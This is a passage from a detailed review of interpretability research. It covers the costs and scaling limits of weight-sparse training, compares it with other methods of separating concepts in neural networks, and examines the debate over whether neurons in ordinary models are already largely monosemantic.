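Running the finished model would benefit most from sparse kernels, because nearly all its large multiplications use the sparse weights. Training also has to compute gradients. For each weight matrix, it performs three multiplications of about the same size:

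| What the multiplication computes | What it multiplies | Can sparse weights speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's output | Weights and activations | Yes |
| The gradient for earlier layers | Weights and gradients from later layers | Yes |
| The gradient of the weights | Activations and gradients from later layers | No |

The gradient of the weights must be computed for all 4 million positions in the example, because any zero weight might become nonzero again and the update determines which ones do. Even if the other two multiplications took no time, training would be only three times as fast, so the estimate of 100 to 1,000 days would fall to between 33 and 333 days. Gao and colleagues think software could approximate the gradient calculation or spread it over many updates.

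The optimiser needs a lot of memory for the same reason. AdamW stores two running averages for every position, so the example matrix needs 8 million stored numbers to train 4,000 nonzero weights. When the researchers kept only the most important averages, training got noticeably worse. They suggest trying simpler optimisers that store fewer averages.

Tightening the limit gradually also uses extra compute. The share of nonzero weights usually doesn't fall below 1% until just before the halfway point of training, so the CUDA cores would be slower for almost half of the run. Gao and colleagues have tried schedules that remove most weights in the first few steps, and these reached a similar final loss. Better ways of restarting dead neurons could also save some compute.

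Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones, because even a chip designed for them could remove at most part of the inefficiency. A chip for dense matrices can move numbers between its arithmetic circuits in a fixed, regular pattern. When the nonzero weights are scattered, any number in memory may have to reach any arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that could hold more arithmetic circuits.

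This argument is about how much compute each useful multiplication takes. It doesn't establish how many a sparse model needs, so it doesn't show how much of the 100- to 1,000-fold gap must remain. But the researchers expect enough of the gap to remain that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way. They see more promise in combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, since a GPU can easily skip a whole block of neurons. Barez and colleagues still listed the extra compute as an obstacle in November 2026.

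### The costs compared

Other methods report much smaller costs, although they measure them in different ways:

| Method | Size | What it constrains | Change in capability | Extra compute or other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | 0.9–14.8 million nonzero weights | Number of connections | Higher loss at the same total size | 100–1,000 times for similar capability |
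| SoLU with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | Up to about 50 billion parameters | Activations | Like an ordinary model 5% smaller to 5% larger | Roughly that difference in size |
| Logical units (Oskin) | 125 million parameters | Values the units read | Parity claimed | Same number of parameters |
| Retrained attention (Draye and colleagues) | 124 million and 7 billion parameters | Links between tokens | Loss limit 0.02 or 0.04 above the original | Retraining a finished model |
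| Deleting 70% of weights (Zhang) | Vision transformer with 74,160 nodes | Number of connections | Accuracy 80.4%, or 81.6% with extra training alone | Retraining a finished model |
| Topographic penalty (Ranka and colleagues) | Small vision transformer | Differences between neighbouring neurons | Accuracy down from 61.2% to 59.6% at the strongest setting | An added penalty |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | Which weights learn a labelled topic | Like an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute | Labels for the topic |
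| Concept module (Guide Labs) | 8 billion parameters | Final vector for each token | Within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with more compute | Labels for 11 billion passages |

These numbers don't give a fair ranking of the methods. A rise of 0.02 in loss isn't comparable to a fall of one percentage point in accuracy, and the methods separate concepts to very different degrees. The methods that reduce performance least still let most of the network mix concepts. SoLU's LayerNorm let hidden features reach later layers, the retrained attention models still have dense MLPs, and Guide Labs adds its concepts after dense transformer layers. Superposition can therefore still lower the loss in all of these models.

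Some claims that sparsity doesn't reduce performance still allow for a small reduction. Draye and colleagues set loss limits that correspond to perplexity about 2% and 4% higher than the original models', a small increase for closing more than 99% of the attention links.

### Oskin's claim of parity

Oskin makes the strongest claim, that his logical units match a conventional transformer "throughout". His baseline is a GELU model with the same 12 layers and 125 million parameters. The two designs differ only in their MLP layers and in the values their attention heads copy. He trained both for one pass through the same web text, with the same optimiser and schedule. The comparison is fair at equal size, but models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of time to train.

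Oskin reports that his model matched the baseline on perplexity on held-out text and on LAMBADA, and scored slightly higher on BLiMP. BLiMP uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

It is hard to judge how close the match is because he doesn't give the baseline's scores in his text or tables. In his own models, adding the variance floor lowered held-out perplexity from 23.2 to 20.1 (a fall in loss from 3.14 to 3.00) and raised the BLiMP score from 78.2% to 81.9%. These gains show that the floor repaired most of the damage from the crispness penalty, but not whether any remained compared with a GELU model.

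With a single random seed, a real difference from the baseline of one or two percentage points in LAMBADA accuracy could also easily go unnoticed. Accuracy ranged from 22.3% to 24.9% among four versions of the model that differed only in how strongly training penalised the GELU part of each unit. It didn't rise or fall steadily with the penalty, so some of this variation may be chance.

The parity also depends on the GELU that Oskin's main model blends into every unit. In his earlier designs, training failed when more than about half the units were purely logical, and it failed sooner as that share grew. The follow-up succeeded without GELU, which he credits to an extra loss term.

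The results are good evidence that these units don't cause a large loss in quality at 125 million parameters. They are much weaker evidence that a model can separate concepts without losing quality, because this model's deeper layers still spread abstract concepts over many units. Oskin says that making the units legible doesn't remove the pressure towards superposition.

### New combinations

A model trained for separated features can also have about the same average loss as another model but do worse in rare situations. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires the model to combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, and that separation raises the loss on those tokens by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.001, and Draye and colleagues allowed increases at least 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues point out that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition may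 differ in their reasoning or in how much they gain from reinforcement learning.

The concern is greatest for Oskin's decorrelation penalty, which discourages units from sharing concepts. LAMBADA accuracy was 23.9% at the strongest setting and 23.2% without the penalty, so the ordinary tests showed no loss of capability. Oskin proposes testing new combinations next.

A suitable test would leave certain combinations out of the training text. For example, the text could include many passages about kings and queens abdicating, and others that describe a margrave as a kind of ruler, but none about a margrave abdicating. Researchers could compare how well separated and ordinary models continue a passage about a margrave who abdicates. If the two models had the same loss on ordinary text but the separated one did worse on this passage, the difference would measure how much capability it loses by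 not sharing.

The existing tests of other methods don't isolate this ability. Draye and colleagues tested their retrained 7-billion-parameter model on some of the benchmarks used for the original, and it largely kept its performance. Benchmarks are a broader check than loss alone, but success on them doesn't show whether the model had seen similar combinations in training. Gao and colleagues measured capability only by pretraining loss, and their 20 tasks involve common patterns in Python code.

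## Whether the results hold beyond small models

The clearest circuits in weight-sparse models come from small networks predicting which of two continuations follows a few lines of Python. The method could fail in different ways on larger models, harder behaviours and other kinds of data. Researchers have also begun to question the method's premise, because neurons in large ordinary models may mix concepts less than most of the field believed.

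### Larger models

Gao and colleagues write that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge". According to t3n's German news report *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Leo Gao said the model is at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly.

If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 100 million nonzero weights has 100 billion weights in total, and ordinary training software has to process all of them. Allowing a larger share of nonzero weights avoids this, but gives each neuron more connections. The study of Lean proofs used a larger share. Its model has about seven times as many nonzero weights as the largest model in the circuit-size comparison by Gao and colleagues, but it is far less sparse, so it doesn't test whether extreme sparsity works in larger models.

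Other methods have reached much larger systems:

| Claim | Method | Largest system in the tests | What stayed mixed or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller circuits | Weight-sparse training | 14.8 million nonzero weights | Concepts in harder tasks |
| Smaller circuits | Retrained attention | 7 billion parameters | MLP layers and residual channels |
| Smaller circuits | Rewriting a matrix as sparse factors | 27 billion parameters | Every matrix except the one replaced |
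| Addressable concepts | Routing "California" to one channel | 303 million parameters | All other concepts |
| Addressable concepts | Named units in Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | The layers that compute the concepts |
| Clean edits | Changing one logical unit | 125 million parameters | New phrasings of an edited fact |
| Clean edits | Removing a topic's module | 5 billion parameters | Concepts inside the module |

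The larger systems separate less of the model, or separate it more coarsely. For example, Steerling-8B's named units come after all its transformer layers, so they don't show that training can produce small circuits inside an 8-billion-parameter model. Removable modules have the best evidence of scaling because they worked about as well as data filtering across a range of model sizes, but each module covers a whole subject.

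Gao and colleagues hope to raise their limit by combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts. They found that weight sparsity let them leave more activations nonzero before features became polysemantic. Expert sparsity might similarly let them keep more nonzero weights, because each token would use only some of them. For example, if a model split 100 million nonzero weights equally among ten experts and ran one expert per token, each token would use 10 million.

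### Other kinds of data

Python suits this research because quotes and brackets follow exact rules, and part of the training data was deliberately simple and repetitive. Drori's work on short stories is a first test on English, where sparse training helped less with questions than with pronouns. Lean is a formal language, like Python. Zhang's study of photographs involved deleting weights from a finished model, so it provides little evidence about training an image model to be sparse.

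Ordinary web text is probably harder for sparse models than Python code. A few hundred constructs cover much of Python, but web text refers to millions of people, places and events, most of them rare. Rare features gain the most from overlapping, and a sparse model with a few thousand channels can't give each feature its own channel.

### Why simple tasks may mislead

Closing a string correctly takes only a short algorithm, which is to remember the opening quote and repeat it. The model learned almost exactly this algorithm, and nine edges were enough to carry it out. This result shows that sparse training can expose a short algorithm when one exists.

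Deception may have no single algorithm. A model could mislead someone by saying something false, by leaving out a fact, or by saying something true that invites the wrong conclusion. Each of these draws on what the model knows about the subject and the listener. Planning is also difficult to study with the existing tasks, because they score a single next token and a plan may affect hundreds. A researcher could still write prompts where one possible next word is deceptive and another is honest, and pruning would probably return a circuit, but that circuit might cover only one of the ways the model deceives.

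Even a faithful circuit could be too large to read. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. At one minute per edge, a person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read a circuit with 200,000 edges, and would then still have to work out how the edges fit together. Gao and colleagues expect that, even if all goes well, their own method will give extremely large circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models. They also consider the worse possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

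Experiments on the current models can't show whether the results hold for larger ones, because a model at the level of GPT-1 is too weak to plan or deceive in the ways that worry researchers. The hardest behaviour Gao and colleagues have studied closely is tracking a variable's type. Their announcement says that circuits for such behaviours are harder to explain completely, though partial explanations still predict what the model does, and that large parts of their models' computation remain unexplained. t3n reports that Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who wasn't involved in the work, doubts that the technique will work on larger models with many harder tasks.

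### Larger, narrower and automated versions

Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way. Instead, they propose a series of interpretable "model organisms" up to the level of GPT-3. The term comes from biology, where researchers study simple species such as fruit flies to learn about others. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 within a few years, according to t3n.

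The plan relies on circuits having common patterns, or motifs, that recur in sparse and dense models of every size. If they do, researchers could use a motif found in the sparse model to decide what to look for in a larger one. It is encouraging that dense models also miscounted brackets in long lists, but a shared mistake on one task is weak evidence for a general rule. Some behaviours may also appear only in models above the level of GPT-3, and researchers could not use the model organisms to study those.

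Another proposal is to bridge a sparse model to a capable dense one on a narrow set of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Gao and colleagues think this could contribute to a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Bridging on narrow text would need far less computation than copying everything the dense model does. But deception can draw on almost any knowledge, so the sparse model may have to cover more than the narrow set suggests. Someone would also have to collect the examples, and the sparse model might miss kinds of deception that nobody thought to include.

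The third proposal is to let language models read the circuits. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability lacks good basic units to describe, which sparse circuits could supply. The short programs that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim generated for single weights are an early attempt, but most of the nonzero weights they tested had no description that held up on new text. Longer explanations need much more reliable parts. If an account of a behaviour depends on 100 descriptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

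### The claim that ordinary networks are already clean

All these proposals assume that ordinary networks are badly mixed. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that they mostly aren't, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the source of the best-known examples of mixing.

He first revisits those examples. He now thinks the neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts detects pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. This explanation fits the faces and car fronts better than the cat legs, which the neuron also detected.

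Cammarata also disputes that the car feature spreads into unrelated dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature there, later neurons should combine those dog neurons to recover it, but he finds none that do. According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in the same network that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A car would then activate a "dog" neuron because cars and dogs share that pose.

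Many neurons in the network's last layer were hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames its architecture and the tools of the time. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, but he didn't see any neurons that combined unrelated things.

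For language models, he used AI tools to study what makes neurons fire and which tokens they help predict. He also followed some neurons through training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this process, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects, recursive generalization. He thinks it explains most of the remaining cases where a neuron seems to have several functions.

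| Model | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The GPT-2 XL figure comes from a Hindustan Times report, which compares it with 1.7% for the same model in a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. With 500 neurons, the 70% has a margin of sampling error of only about 4 points either way. The result depends much more on how he judges a neuron's meaning.

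### What counts as one job

The rows of that table count different things. A neuron in a recent model such as Qwen3-32B multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a pole. A neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would respond to two things, but each pole would respond to only one. GPT-2 XL's GELU neurons never go far below zero, so in practice they have only one pole.

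The results also depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata's example is a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says the percentages shift with this threshold and that no single score should be relied on heavily. For strong activations, in small samples he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. The tests of SoLU models had a similar weakness because they used only each neuron's strongest activations.

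Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection to the definition has force because people can connect almost any two things after the fact. For example, "diy" links "iy" to "do it yourself", but a person told only that a neuron detects "iy" wouldn't predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

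Nanda also worries that understanding much of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. As thezvi points out, the figures of 1.7% and 90% for the share of understandable neurons aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a simple jump from one to the other.

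### Tests since the essay

In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which followed in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They test descriptions partly by using them to predict a neuron's activations and to write new inputs that activate it. These tests answer Nanda's objection better than reading examples does, because a description vague enough to cover everything would predict badly. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent replication.

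*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer on each token and setting the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the blocks chosen for a token raised the loss by 2.9%. The test did not remove any neurons from a shared block that runs on every token. Counting that block raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

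inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
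| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron in the largest model had one clear function, a full account of one prediction would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. A circuit for a single behaviour should need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons.

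Neurons in a mixture of experts may also look more selective than they are. The model's router sends each block only some of the tokens, so a neuron whose block receives mostly chemistry will look like a chemistry neuron. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of block depends less on the token. Their study of Cammarata's 90% figure is still to come.

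Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning, although its inputs have little in common. Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact is spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

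Some evidence against this comes from a small model. *DUNE* (2026) uses Gemma 3 270M to test its method of splitting neurons into more specific subunits. It describes one neuron that responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. It is hard to interpret either pair as one broad concept. But these are a few examples from a model about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata's strongest claims concern larger models.

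### What this means for sparse training

If Cammarata is right, developers have much less reason to use sparse training just to get readable neurons. Sparse training also becomes harder as models grow, while he expects larger ordinary models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But ordinary architectural changes made the last layer of his own image model readable, so training choices still matter. The legibility scores of Oskin's sigmoid neurons also suggest that changes of this kind, which need little extra compute, can help.

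Even if neurons were readable, the connections between them would still be dense. A neuron in an ordinary model reads from and writes to nearly every residual channel, and the argument for readable neurons does not extend to those channels. Weight sparsity could therefore still help researchers see how one concept leads to another.

Editing would remain difficult too. A neuron that detects V-shapes has a single meaning, but changing it to alter how the model recognizes cats would also affect how it recognizes cars. Editing the "John" neuron's output weights could change answers about both password crackers and the Gospels. To delete a fact spread over many neurons, a developer has to find and change enough of them, even when each one is readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons steered models about as well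 as trained methods did, but that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. Clean neurons don't solve this problem, but assigning such knowledge to a removable region during training addresses it.

If Cammarata is wrong, and his descriptions fit only because they are loose, the original reason for sparse training still holds. But the descriptions researchers have given to nodes in sparse models might then be too loose as well. In a fair comparison, the same describers would describe neurons from a sparse and a dense model with equal loss, without knowing which model each neuron came from. The descriptions would then be scored on new text, including text that activates the neurons only weakly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran a similar comparison on single weights, and the sparse story model did better than the dense one, but both models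 were tiny.
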